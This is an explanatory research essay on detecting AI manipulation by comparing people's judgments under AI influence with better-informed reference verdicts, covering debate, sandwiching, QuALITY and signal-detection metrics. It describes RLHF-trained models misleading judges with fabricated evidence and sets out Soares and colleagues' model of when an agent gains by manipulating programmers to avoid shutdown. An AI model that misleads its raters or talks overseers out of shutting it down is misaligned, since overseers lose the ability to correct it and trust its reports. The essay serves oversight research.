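# Measuring AI Manipulation by Comparing Human Judgments with Better-Informed Ones

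## What the comparison is meant to detect

Roughly speaking, an AI system manipulates a person when it changes what the person believes or does other than by giving good reasons. No instrument detects this directly. One substitute is to compare the judgments people make under the system's influence with those that they, or others like them, make on the same question with more time, more evidence or expert help. A gap between the two suggests that the system may have misled people.

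In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to assess a language model's answer to a question about a passage of several thousand words. The person who decides in such a set-up is the *judge*. The judges had the passage in front of them but little chance of reading all of it. One question asked whether redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals would improve the publications overall or bring publishers more money. The model chose the second answer and supported it with quotations full of economic figures, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. A judge approved the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The answer key, which came from three to five readers per question working without a time limit, gave the other answer. With as much time, the judge would presumably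 have rejected the model's answer too. Most of the method's difficulties come from this assumption, which nobody tested by giving the same judge more time.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Rational persuasion works through reasons the other person can examine. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, give the example of an assistant that gets a user to exercise by describing the benefits for the heart. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, add that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. Deception aims to create a false belief. Coercion, such as a serious threat, takes away a person's acceptable alternatives but leaves their thinking intact.

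Manipulation overlaps with these, and philosophers disagree about where the boundaries lie. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, as does *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Gabriel and colleagues note that some philosophers instead treat manipulation as a special case of deception. On either view, someone can manipulate without saying anything false. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person who wants to keep a traveller off a plane mentions some real, recent crashes.

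Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, proposed a definition with machines in mind. A system's communication is manipulative if a person registers something from it and then responds in a way that benefits the system, and if that response has at least one of these causes:

- the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state, which may be a false belief but also a misplaced desire or emotion;
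- the person was under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not doing what it says.

Each cause comes from a different philosophical account of manipulation. Kenton and colleagues joined the causes with "or" because each account on its own leaves out familiar tactics. Defining manipulation as trickery excludes charm and peer pressure, while defining it as pressure excludes trickery.

The clause about benefit replaces the intention that people look for when they accuse each other of manipulation. Benefit here can mean a better score on the objective that the system's training optimizes. A false statement that doesn't benefit the system is then an error, and nobody has to decide whether a language model intends anything. But this makes the definition broad. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may qualify as manipulation, and so may an emotional story or a joke that works by briefly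 making the listener believe something false. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and say that, for safety purposes, they would rather be aware of all such behaviour. They also acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as bypassing deliberation, which makes it difficult to measure.

Carroll and colleagues instead broke manipulation into four components: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each has its own measurement problem.

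A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing the training set-up as a causal diagram and checking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person's beliefs or behaviour. But a system may never act on such an incentive, and a language model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data. Intent would distinguish systematic manipulation from accident. Carroll and colleagues define intent as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Some of the proposed tests for intent require access to the system's model of the world, which an outsider can't readily inspect in a language model.

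Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them may not measure this well, because people can be mistaken about how a system works and the question itself may prompt a yes. Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably does, since influence that a person knows about and meaningfully assents to is persuasion. Gabriel and colleagues say only that covertness is a common feature of manipulation, neither necessary nor sufficient. Recent publications tend to qualify their wording on this point. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as "often" operating covertly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers to influence without a person's "full" awareness or understanding.

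The last thing to detect is harm. In the formulation that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off on balance had it not happened, so measuring harm requires a baseline. The person's state before the encounter is a poor baseline because people change anyway, often for the better, and counting every change as harm would mean that a news service harms every reader it informs. A better baseline is how the person would have turned out without the system, but researchers then have to define "without". For a social media feed, it could mean a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform. Akbulut and colleagues point out that experimenters are also not allowed to inflict real harm on their participants, so they have to measure changed beliefs and low-stakes choices instead.

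### The better-informed person as a baseline

Another possible baseline for judging influence is a better-informed verdict. On this proposal, influence is suspect when it moves people away from what they would conclude if they had the relevant information and reasoned soundly about it. That conclusion is called the *idealized judgment*. Nobody can observe it, because nobody has all the relevant information or reasons soundly throughout. Experimenters instead use a *reference verdict*, an answer they treat as right, which usually comes from people with more time, evidence or expertise, or from an answer key.

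If good persuasion withstands scrutiny, as the account of rational persuasion above suggests, then a conviction it produces should survive more scrutiny. If another hour with the source undoes a judge's conviction, that conviction rested on something other than the merits of the case. The test doesn't require knowing the system's intentions or asking judges what they noticed. It also works for the traveller put off flying by reports of real plane crashes, who would probably board if they also knew how many flights land safely.

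Comparing verdicts also has the advantage of not requiring an exact definition of manipulation, which may not be available. The forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews every approach to such a definition that its author could think of, and guesses that no exact definition exists, or at least none that would help with the technical problem of building safe systems.

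The comparison leaves out part of the concept of manipulation. Suppose a chatbot shames a smoker into quitting. The smoker ends up where a better-informed smoker would probably stand, so the comparison detects nothing, although the chatbot used exactly the kind of pressure that Kenton and colleagues had in mind. Akbulut and colleagues would say that the smoker has suffered a *process harm*, damage to a person's capacity to deliberate, without an *outcome harm*. The comparison detects only bad outcomes, and only on questions that have a better-informed answer to compare with. It also flags honest mistakes. An adviser who sincerely believes a wrong answer and argues for it well will pull judges away from the reference verdict just as a manipulator would, so "suspect" is the right word for what the test finds.

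### Why it matters who can be talked round

Some safety researchers care most about the judgment of the people in charge of the system. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system must tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, preserve their ability to do so, and tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also not manipulate or deceive its programmers. Without this last condition the others offer little protection, because the system could talk its operators out of shutting it down.

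Soares and colleagues show with a small model how the temptation arises. An agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent collects the ordinary value of its work. If somebody does, it collects a fixed payoff *c* for shutting down. Let the agent's normal course of action be worth *v*, with probability *p* that the button stays unpressed. A manipulative course costs the agent *k*, and so is worth only *v* − *k*, but it raises the probability that the button stays unpressed by *d*. The manipulative course has the higher expected value whenever

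*d*(*v* − *k* − *c*) > *pk*.

The left side is the gain from avoiding shutdown more often, and the right side is the loss from manipulation in the cases where nobody would have pressed the button anyway. For example, with *v* = 10, *k* = 1, *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4, manipulation benefits the agent whenever the payoff for shutdown is below 7.75. If that payoff is very high, the agent instead gains by provoking its programmers into pressing the button.

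Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing manipulation fails, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has reason to search for ways of shifting their beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. That argument counts against any safeguard that only lists forbidden tactics, and it gives some reason to look at the judgment the overseer ends up with. But they also point out that an action can be innocent even if it makes the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button. For example, an agent might take extra care to make a new subsystem corrigible, and its programmers might correctly conclude that they have less to worry about.

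An overseer's change of mind does not by itself mean that oversight has failed. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them", and reports that no algorithm developed by then satisfied all the 2015 criteria for corrigibility. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which influence is inappropriate. The comparison with better-informed verdicts offers one workable reading, which is that influence is inappropriate when it moves overseers away from the decision they would have made had they known more.

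The worry extends beyond a future agent with a shutdown button to models trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to imitate those ratings, and then adjust the first model until it scores well with the second. The raters are overseers, and the training rewards whatever wins their approval. Carroll and colleagues conclude that, without constraints, a system trained this way likely has an incentive to win approval by any means possible, including manipulation. Gabriel and colleagues say the likely result is a decrease in overall human control. The open-access evidence on whether trained models act on this incentive comes from an experiment designed to test it.

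### What an experiment can show

Two designs are common in this research. In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge decides whether to accept it. The assigned answer is usually wrong half the time. In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. Proponents of debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Kenton and colleagues share this hope but warn that, for any system with an incentive to convince people, a simple lie may sometimes work better than a complicated truth. Experimenters may also add a *control condition*, in which people answer the same question without the AI's influence.

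Results from such experiments can support claims of quite different strength, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that the judge's belief changed. Akbulut and colleagues tested for this with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was covertly arguing for one side, and then stated their final position. The control group instead read information cards that also leaned to one side, so that both groups saw slanted material. Akbulut and colleagues call this measure *persuasive* efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy, because the people who changed their minds may have been responding to good arguments.

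A stronger claim is that the judge moved away from the reference verdict. The open-access case doesn't quite show this. The judge gave the wrong answer, but saw the question and the model's argument together, so there is no record of what the judge would have said before reading the argument. To show movement, an experimenter needs an earlier verdict from the same judge or a control condition.

The strongest claim is that the AI's method caused the error. Judges also make errors for reasons unrelated to manipulation, such as a hard question, too little time, or an honest mistake by the model that they cannot check. To isolate the method, an experiment must keep the wrong answer fixed and change only how the system argues for it. Wen and colleagues came close to this on their reading questions. They compared how often judges accepted wrong answers from one model before and after RLHF, using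 only questions that both versions got wrong, and did not tell the judges which version they were reading. Each question had two options, so both versions defended the same wrong answer. On the open-access question, the earlier version argued loosely about subscriptions and publication costs, while the later version gave the quotations and figures. If judges accept the later version's wrong answers more often, the arguments must be the cause. The comparison does not show which feature of the arguments is responsible. It could be the invented evidence or merely tidier prose. Counting *manipulative cues*, recognizable tactics such as guilt or false urgency, would not settle this, because a model can use such tactics often and change few minds.

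## Where the better-informed verdict comes from

Experimenters need a correct answer before they can say that a judge accepted a wrong one. Researchers have used the answers of readers with ample time, experts, exam keys, briefing books, or the way events turned out. Each source captures only part of the idealized judgment, so "errors" in two experiments may be departures from different standards.

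### Considered judgment as the standard

Human judgments often can't be checked against the truth, because on many important questions nobody knows it, and on questions of value people disagree about whether it exists. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed using people's own considered judgment as the standard instead. They were writing about how to train AI systems to do what people want, but the argument also applies to measuring manipulation.

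Irving and Askell start from the premise that human values are too complex to write down as rules, so developers have to ask people about particular cases and train a system on the answers. But people often answer badly. They have biases, and they lack specialist knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for instance, is a question of both medicine and law. Some problems, like designing the best transit system, take more thought than anyone can give them. And some answers hold only locally, such as how much of an investor's money a player in an economic game should return. Irving and Askell believe a right answer still exists in such cases. They suggest defining it as what the person would say after learning of their own biases, with access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this end state *reflective equilibrium*, and it is the most demanding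 form of the idealized judgment.

Irving and Askell themselves call it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual people, and they expect disagreements between people and between cultures to remain even after it is reached. They cite Sugden's objection that a human being is not a rational entity inside an error-prone psychological shell. If that is right, removing the errors may not reveal a settled answer, and what a person concludes after long reflection might depend on which facts they learned first. These doubts matter a good deal when the question is how to vote, though not much when it is about the plot of a short story.

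People will most want an AI's advice when they have no other way to find the answer, but in those cases researchers can't tell whether the advice misled anyone. Irving and Askell propose starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. The wrong answer must also be plausible, because otherwise honest advisers will win even when the judge is poor.

### Five sources of a verdict

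Experimenters can get the answer they treat as right in five main ways.

| Source | Who supplies it | Main cost | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time | Readers or raters without a deadline, or the judge on a second attempt | Paid hours for every passage or case | Thorough reasoning, without new knowledge |
| More evidence | Researchers who hand over material that the judge lacked | Preparing the material, and the time people need to study it | Full information, as far as the researchers thought to include it |
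| Expert help | Specialists in the subject | Fees, and the scarcity of specialists | Background knowledge and trained reasoning |
| Answer key | The authors of a test, or a direct check of the facts | Little for each use, once the key exists | The conclusion, without the reasoning that leads to it |
| Hindsight | People who have seen the outcome | Waiting, and any harm done in the meantime | Knowledge of consequences, including those that depended on luck |

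These sources overlap in practice. Several of the experiments on AI advice use the reading test QuALITY, whose answer key records what people concluded when they had more time.

### Readers without a deadline

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, wanted questions that people could answer after reading a whole text but not after skimming it. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They include science fiction stories, magazine articles and parts of a book on open access, which is presumably where the question about journals came from. Pang and colleagues built the test in stages:

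1. Twenty-two freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, wrote ten questions for each of their passages, with four answer options per question. Two writers worked on each passage.
2. Five people tried each question against the clock. They read the question and the options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage, and then had 5 more seconds to answer.
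3. Another three to five people read the passage carefully and answered with no time limit. They spent roughly 50 to 60 minutes on each passage and its 20 questions.
4. The majority answer became the key. The writer's own answer counted as a vote but could not break a tie.

Pang and colleagues dropped any question that had no majority answer or that most of the careful readers considered ambiguous or unanswerable. This left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions. About half of these form a "hard" subset, which most of the people working under a time limit answered incorrectly. The whole process cost $9.10 per question.

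As a check, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer 367 of the questions without a time limit. The majority answer matched the key on 97.0% of the easier questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. So two sets of careful readers disagreed on about one in nine of the hard questions, which are the ones that suit experiments on misleading advice. Some of those disagreements may come from errors in the key. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark that reused some of the questions, corrected or deleted those with annotation errors.

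The careful readers were crowd workers rather than scholars, and they had an hour. They earned a bonus of 50 cents for each question on which they agreed with the majority about whether it had an answer and what the answer was. The simplest way to earn the bonus was to read carefully. But Pang and colleagues classed about 28% of a sample of 500 questions as requiring interpretation or a grasp of symbolism, and on these the bonus may have favoured conventional readings over more perceptive ones.

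It's less clear what readers gain from the extra time. Pang and colleagues argue that the questions require reasoning over the full passage. They gave models excerpts found by using the correct answer as the search query, and the best model still scored only 78.3%, about 15 points below people. *L-Eval* reports the opposite, that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most of the questions. The models of 2021 may have reasoned poorly about the right excerpts. The readers' own ratings also support *L-Eval*'s claim. Even for the hard questions, only about a quarter of the ratings indicated that a third or more of the passage was needed. If *L-Eval* is right, a careful reader's main advantage is often having found the right few paragraphs. An adviser can then give a hurried judge much of the benefit of an hour's reading by quoting those paragraphs honestly, or do as much harm by leaving them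 out or inventing others.

The same answer key can serve experiments that handicap judges in different ways. The judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues lacked only time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) never showed judges the passage, only the arguments and short quotations that the advisers chose to reveal. Those judges lacked evidence, which extra thought could not replace. The experiment used only fictional stories from the hard subset and offered two answers per question, the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers had most often picked as the best decoy. Before the arguments began, the judges' estimates of the chance that a given answer was right lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. This makes for a fairly clean starting point, since hardly any judges brought outside knowledge that could help.

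### Sandwiching: experts check at the end

Suppose some people with no medical training want to get sound medical advice from a language model. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with many outdated findings and uninformed social media posts. The group may question the model however they like, but they may not consult a clinician or the medical literature. When they are satisfied, clinicians check the advice they got.

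*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain *sandwiching*, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model's abilities lie between those of the non-experts and those of the experts. The experts take no part until the end because the non-experts stand in for future overseers, who may have to supervise systems that know more than any available expert. The experts' verdict then shows whether the non-experts have developed a reliable way of questioning the model, and if the model has fooled them, the experts can catch the mistake before anyone acts on it.

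Bowman and colleagues also ran the first experiment of this kind, in a simplified form. Participants could only talk with the model, whereas Cotra's proposal also lets them retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced live experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams at levels from high school to professional. The other used QuALITY with a limit of five minutes per question. A data-labelling company recruited five people for each task. They first answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter model, which Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be a helpful assistant. They then answered a different 100 questions on their own, so any benefit from practice would favour their unaided scores.

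| Share of correct answers | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 samples of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

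People working with the model did better than the model alone and better than people working without it. They learned to trust it on historical facts but not on arithmetic. On the reading task, they asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, then checked whether the quotation appeared in the story.

The estimates for experts are weaker than they appear. The "experts" on the reading task are the untimed readers described above. The 90% for exam questions is what MMLU's creators supposed a committee of experts would score, and Bowman and colleagues knew of no other human scores on the test. They also left out two participants who had beaten the model's best scores while working alone, one with 84% on the exam questions and the other with 89% on the reading. Bowman and colleagues couldn't fully rule out cheating, but the first seemed to be unusually good at trivia and the second at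 speed-reading. Sandwiching requires non-experts who know less than the model, so they excluded the pair, but they acknowledge that this made it harder to observe cases where the model's help is useless. The pair's scores also show that a five-minute limit does not handicap everyone equally.

Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not. They seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. Their confidence is more worrying, because with the model's help it rose from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the reading questions. Even when the combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the reading. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept false claims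 because they sounded confident and plausible. These errors are not evidence of manipulation, since nobody had told the model to mislead anyone, and they could be identified as errors only because there was an answer key.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because current models are far stronger than the one it used. Its design requires tasks on which experts still outperform the model, and such tasks have become rarer since 2022.

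Irving and Askell suggest choosing questions on which the experts in a field agree. They call the agreed answers "only approximate truth", but good enough for informative experiments. They also warn that people who know a subject don't necessarily judge arguments well, and note some evidence that expert political forecasters do worse than non-experts.

### Answer keys and hindsight

Some answer keys rest on an easily checked fact rather than on anyone's considered judgment. Irving and Askell built a game in which two people argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, only the rectangles the players draw on it and one pixel that each player may reveal at the end. The right answer is obvious to anyone who looks at the photograph. In informal play the honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell are wary of reading much into that, because a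 judge could expose the liar just by asking both players to list details quickly.

These keys are easy to use and hard to dispute, but they exist only where someone already knows the answer. Irving and Askell point out that developers who had such a source of truth would train models on it directly. Experimenters therefore have to assume that people who resist bad advice about cats and dogs, or about exam questions, will also resist bad advice on questions that have no key. Exam keys can also contain mistakes. Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in MMLU during their trial runs, and its maintainers fixed the most systematic ones.

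Sometimes it is enough to know only part of what a correct verdict requires. Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned White-sounding or African American-sounding names to around 5,000 résumés, sent them to real employers, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Most people would agree that the name should not affect who gets an interview, even though nobody knows which applicants deserved one. Irving and Askell suggest running debates over such résumés to see whether argument reduces or amplifies the bias. An experimenter could measure this without knowing the correct verdict on any applicant.

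Hindsight provides a better-informed verdict on questions that nobody could answer at the time. Irving and Askell draw an analogy with Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found that some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals, and continued to for years. Tetlock could establish this because events eventually settled the questions. Much of the difficulty was finding enough good questions. For advice on serious matters, waiting can also be dangerous, since the harm may already have happened by the time the answer is known. Sandwiching is partly an attempt to avoid that danger.

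Outcomes also reflect luck. A patient may choose the treatment with the better odds and die of it. The choice would look wrong in hindsight, even though no amount of reflection beforehand would have changed it. Hindsight therefore includes knowledge of the future, which is more than "all the relevant information" usually means. Researchers have nonetheless used hindsight ratings to train models as well as to assess people's choices.

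### The same person or a better-informed stranger

The right vote depends on what the voter cares about, so political scientists who wanted to know how well people vote had to work out what each voter would have done with better information. In *Voting Correctly*, Lau and Redlawsk (1997) did this by going back to the same voter. They call a vote correct if the person would have cast it with full information.

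Their participants took part in a mock presidential campaign, which Rutgers University's profile *Richard Lau* describes. The candidates were composites, built from the traits and policies of real politicians. Information about them scrolled across a computer screen, and participants had a fixed time to choose which items to open. After voting, participants received briefing books on their chosen candidate and one other. In a four-candidate primary, the computer picked a rival with views close to the first choice's. The researchers encouraged participants to switch, without embarrassment, if the new information warranted it.

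*An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, 2008) reports that about two-thirds of participants kept their original vote. *How Voters Decide* (Lau and Redlawsk, 2006) puts the figure for primary voters at 70%. These numbers depend on the study design. People may stick with a vote to avoid admitting a mistake, which would make them look better informed than they were. The choice of rival candidate also matters, since a voter deciding between two similar candidates may switch for a small reason.

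The measure also takes a lot of experimental time, so Lau and Redlawsk devised a substitute that works with ordinary surveys. It combines the voter's own preferences and the issues the voter considers important with experts' judgments of where the candidates stand. Lau and colleagues report that the two measures correlated at about 0.61 and agreed in just over 74% of cases. For about a quarter of the voters, two reasonable estimates of the same person's informed choice gave different results, which should lower confidence in a single reference verdict on this type of question.

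Bartels's *Uninformed votes* (1996) instead simulated an informed electorate, using surveys taken after six American presidential elections. As Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter?*, later explained, the study compared voters' actual choices with those they would have made if "fully informed". It estimated the missing choices from better-informed people with similar social and demographic characteristics. In outline, the chance that a person votes for a given candidate is

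P = Φ[*I* · *a*(*x*) + (1 − *I*) · *b*(*x*)].

Here *x* stands for the person's characteristics and *I* for their political knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1. The functions *a* and *b*, which the surveys determine, describe how the best-informed and least-informed people with those characteristics tend to vote, and Φ converts the resulting score into a probability. Setting *I* to 1 for everyone gives the simulated electorate. Suppose 60% of well-informed schoolteachers of a certain age and region support a candidate, as do 45% of poorly informed ones. The simulation gives each poorly informed teacher in that group a 60% chance of supporting the candidate.

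Bartels used this method to test whether poorly informed voters use shortcuts to vote as if they were informed, and whether their mistakes otherwise cancel out across the electorate. The results contradicted both ideas. But the method assumes that knowledge is the only relevant difference between well-informed and poorly informed people whose recorded characteristics match. Well-informed teachers may also care more about politics, or want different things from it. If so, part of the 15-point gap in the example reflects different values, and the simulation counts it as an effect of ignorance.

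AI experiments face the same problem whenever a better-informed stranger supplies the reference verdict. In an example from Irving and Askell, two AI systems debate whether someone should take a holiday in Alaska or Bali. One objection to Bali is that the person's passport won't arrive in time, which any informed stranger could check. Another is that Bali is too hot, but this person prefers too hot to too cold. A well-informed stranger who hates the heat would choose Alaska, and an experimenter who used that choice as the reference verdict would wrongly conclude that an assistant recommending Bali had misled the traveller. The verdict reflects the traveller's own values only if the traveller makes the judgment again with better information, and even then a long briefing may change what the traveller wants.

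Differences in values between judges hardly matter for questions about a story, and readers who never heard the AI have an advantage there. Judges who have already heard its argument may interpret the new evidence in light of it. When values do matter, researchers can randomly assign people from one group either to hear the AI or to get the fuller information. If the group is large enough, the two halves will have roughly the same mix of values. A difference between their verdicts can then show that the AI moved people away from the group's informed view, but not which people it misled.

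## How the gap is turned into a number

The basic measure is the judges' average distance from the reference verdict after they hear from an AI, minus the average distance in the control condition. For a yes-or-no question, let *r* be the reference verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no) and *p* the probability that a judge gives to "yes". Then

*D* = mean |*p* − *r*| with the AI − mean |*p* − *r*| without it.

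A positive *D* means the AI left judges further from the reference verdict than they would have been without it. When judges answer only yes or no, each distance is 0 or 1, and *D* is the change in the error rate. If 40% of judges err on their own and 46% err after hearing the AI, *D* is 0.06. This calculation assumes the reference verdict is correct, so *D* needs to be adjusted for any errors in that verdict.

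The control figure can come from other people, assigned at random to answer without the AI, or from the same judges' earlier answers. Earlier answers show who changed their mind, but committing to an answer might make judges cling to it. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the data and reports no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing an AI's prediction and people who saw it straight away. People may also correct themselves just because they see the question twice, so a careful design gives the control group a second look too.

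### Why belief change is not enough

Persuasion studies often record only how far people move towards the AI's position. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. They recorded how often the model persuaded people and how far confidence shifted towards its side. Among participants who got no feedback, an assistant with a record of only right answers was persuasive 38% of the time, compared with 48% for an assistant with a record of only wrong answers. If persuasion is the only measure, the second assistant looks more effective.

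Belief change can also mean either switching sides or becoming more or less confident, and *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) treats the two separately. A judge who goes from 55% to 45% confidence in the right answer has switched sides after moving only 10 points. Another who goes from 95% to 55% has moved 40 points but still gives the right answer. Counting only switches misses the second judge, who may switch after just one more conversation.

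### Accuracy, false acceptance and truth advantage

Suppose an adviser argues for the right answer on half of a set of two-option questions and for the wrong answer on the other half. Judges who hear no adviser get 60% right. Let *H* be the share of right answers that judges accept from the adviser and *F* the share of wrong ones. *F* is the false acceptance rate. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers,

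accuracy = (*H* + 1 − *F*) / 2.

The following figures for two advisers are invented.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (*H*) | 88% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*F*) | 46% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy (60% without an adviser) | 71% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy when the adviser argues falsely | 54% | 30% |

Both advisers raise average accuracy, A by 11 points and B by 2.5. But A's false arguments lower accuracy from 60% to 54%, which doesn't show in the average because A's true arguments raise accuracy by more. The false acceptance rate must also be compared with a baseline. Without an adviser, 40% of judges would have chosen the wrong answer, so false arguments account for a net 6 points of A's 46% rate and 30 points of B's 70% rate.

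Overall accuracy also depends on how often the adviser is right. In this example, when the advisers are right more than about 77% of the time, B's judges are more accurate than A's, although B still misleads far more of its judges when it is wrong.

The truth advantage is *H* − *F*, which comes to 42 points for A and 25 for B. Unaided judges already favour the truth by 20 points, since 60% choose the right answer and 40% the wrong one. When the adviser argues for each side equally often, the truth advantage is twice the accuracy minus one, so reporting both adds no information. Accuracy no longer determines the truth advantage when the adviser chooses which side to take.

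Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a judge who believes whatever the model says. If the model usually chooses to tell the truth, as current models did on a sample of school mathematics problems, the judge will be very accurate while providing no oversight at all. They propose scoring a set-up by the reward it offers for honesty:

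agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the adviser's answer when the adviser defends the truth, and *p*(false) is the probability when the adviser defends a falsehood. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend a version based on squared errors for practical use.

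This measure is useful to the designer of an oversight scheme, who wants to know what behaviour the scheme would reward in training. It is less useful for assessing harm to the judges, because a set-up can favour the truth by a wide margin and still leave judges worse off whenever the adviser lies, as happens to A's judges.

### Discernment and readiness to accept

A judge may accept a wrong answer because the argument for it looks as good as an argument for a right one, or because the judge accepts nearly everything. Signal detection theory separates these causes. In its model, each argument makes an impression of some strength, and the judge accepts the answer if the impression exceeds a threshold. Impressions vary, but those from arguments for right answers are stronger on average.

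*Sensitivity* (*d′*) is the distance between the average impressions from right and wrong answers, in units of their spread. It is a measure of discernment. *Response bias* (*c*) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to the question of when language models should act, gives the standard formulas:

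*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is zero if judges accept right and wrong answers equally often. A negative bias means they lean towards accepting answers, and a positive bias means they lean towards rejecting them.

For adviser A, *z*(0.88) is about 1.175 and *z*(0.46) is about −0.100, so sensitivity is about 1.28 and bias is about −0.54. For adviser B, the *z* values are about 1.645 and 0.524, so sensitivity is about 1.12 and bias is about −1.08.

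The main difference between the two groups is that B's judges accept answers more readily. If A's judges lowered their threshold until they accepted 70% of wrong answers, as B's do, and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would accept about 96% of right answers, close to the 95% that B's judges accept.

If we count a "hit" whenever unaided judges choose a right answer that the adviser would have defended, they have a sensitivity of about 0.51 and no bias. By this measure, B's arguments more than double sensitivity but raise accuracy by only 2.5 points. With that higher sensitivity and a neutral threshold, B's judges would be right about 71% of the time, but they lose most of this benefit because they accept too readily.

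The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong answers have the same spread. If they don't, a shift in the threshold alone can look like a change in sensitivity. The formulas also fail when judges accept everything or nothing, because *z*(1) and *z*(0) are infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, corrects for this by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases. A judge who accepts all 20 answers then counts as accepting 97.6%.

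The meaning of a "hit" also varies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task in which the overseer looks for evidence of risk or problematic behaviour. A hit in that task means catching a problem, while in research on advice it means accepting a right answer, so an overly trusting overseer would have a positive bias in the first kind of study and a negative bias in the second.

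Debate experiments usually score only the judge's overall verdict, but the same formulas could score judges claim by claim. Judges would rate each claim in a debate as true or false and state their confidence. *H* and *F* would then be the shares of true and false claims, respectively, that they rate as true. A related measure, meta-*d′*, measures on the same scale as *d′* how well a judge's confidence separates correct ratings from mistaken ones. If meta-*d′* is far below *d′*, the judge's confidence is a poor guide to which ratings are correct.

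Scoring each claim separately could show where in a debate the judge went wrong, but it would require a reference verdict for every claim, and claims within one argument are rarely independent. It would also miss an adviser who misleads using only true statements.

### Corrections and harmful reversals

When a judge changes an answer, the change is a *correction* if it goes from wrong to right and a *harmful reversal* if it goes from right to wrong. Net accuracy combines the two, so a larger number of corrections can hide many harmful reversals.

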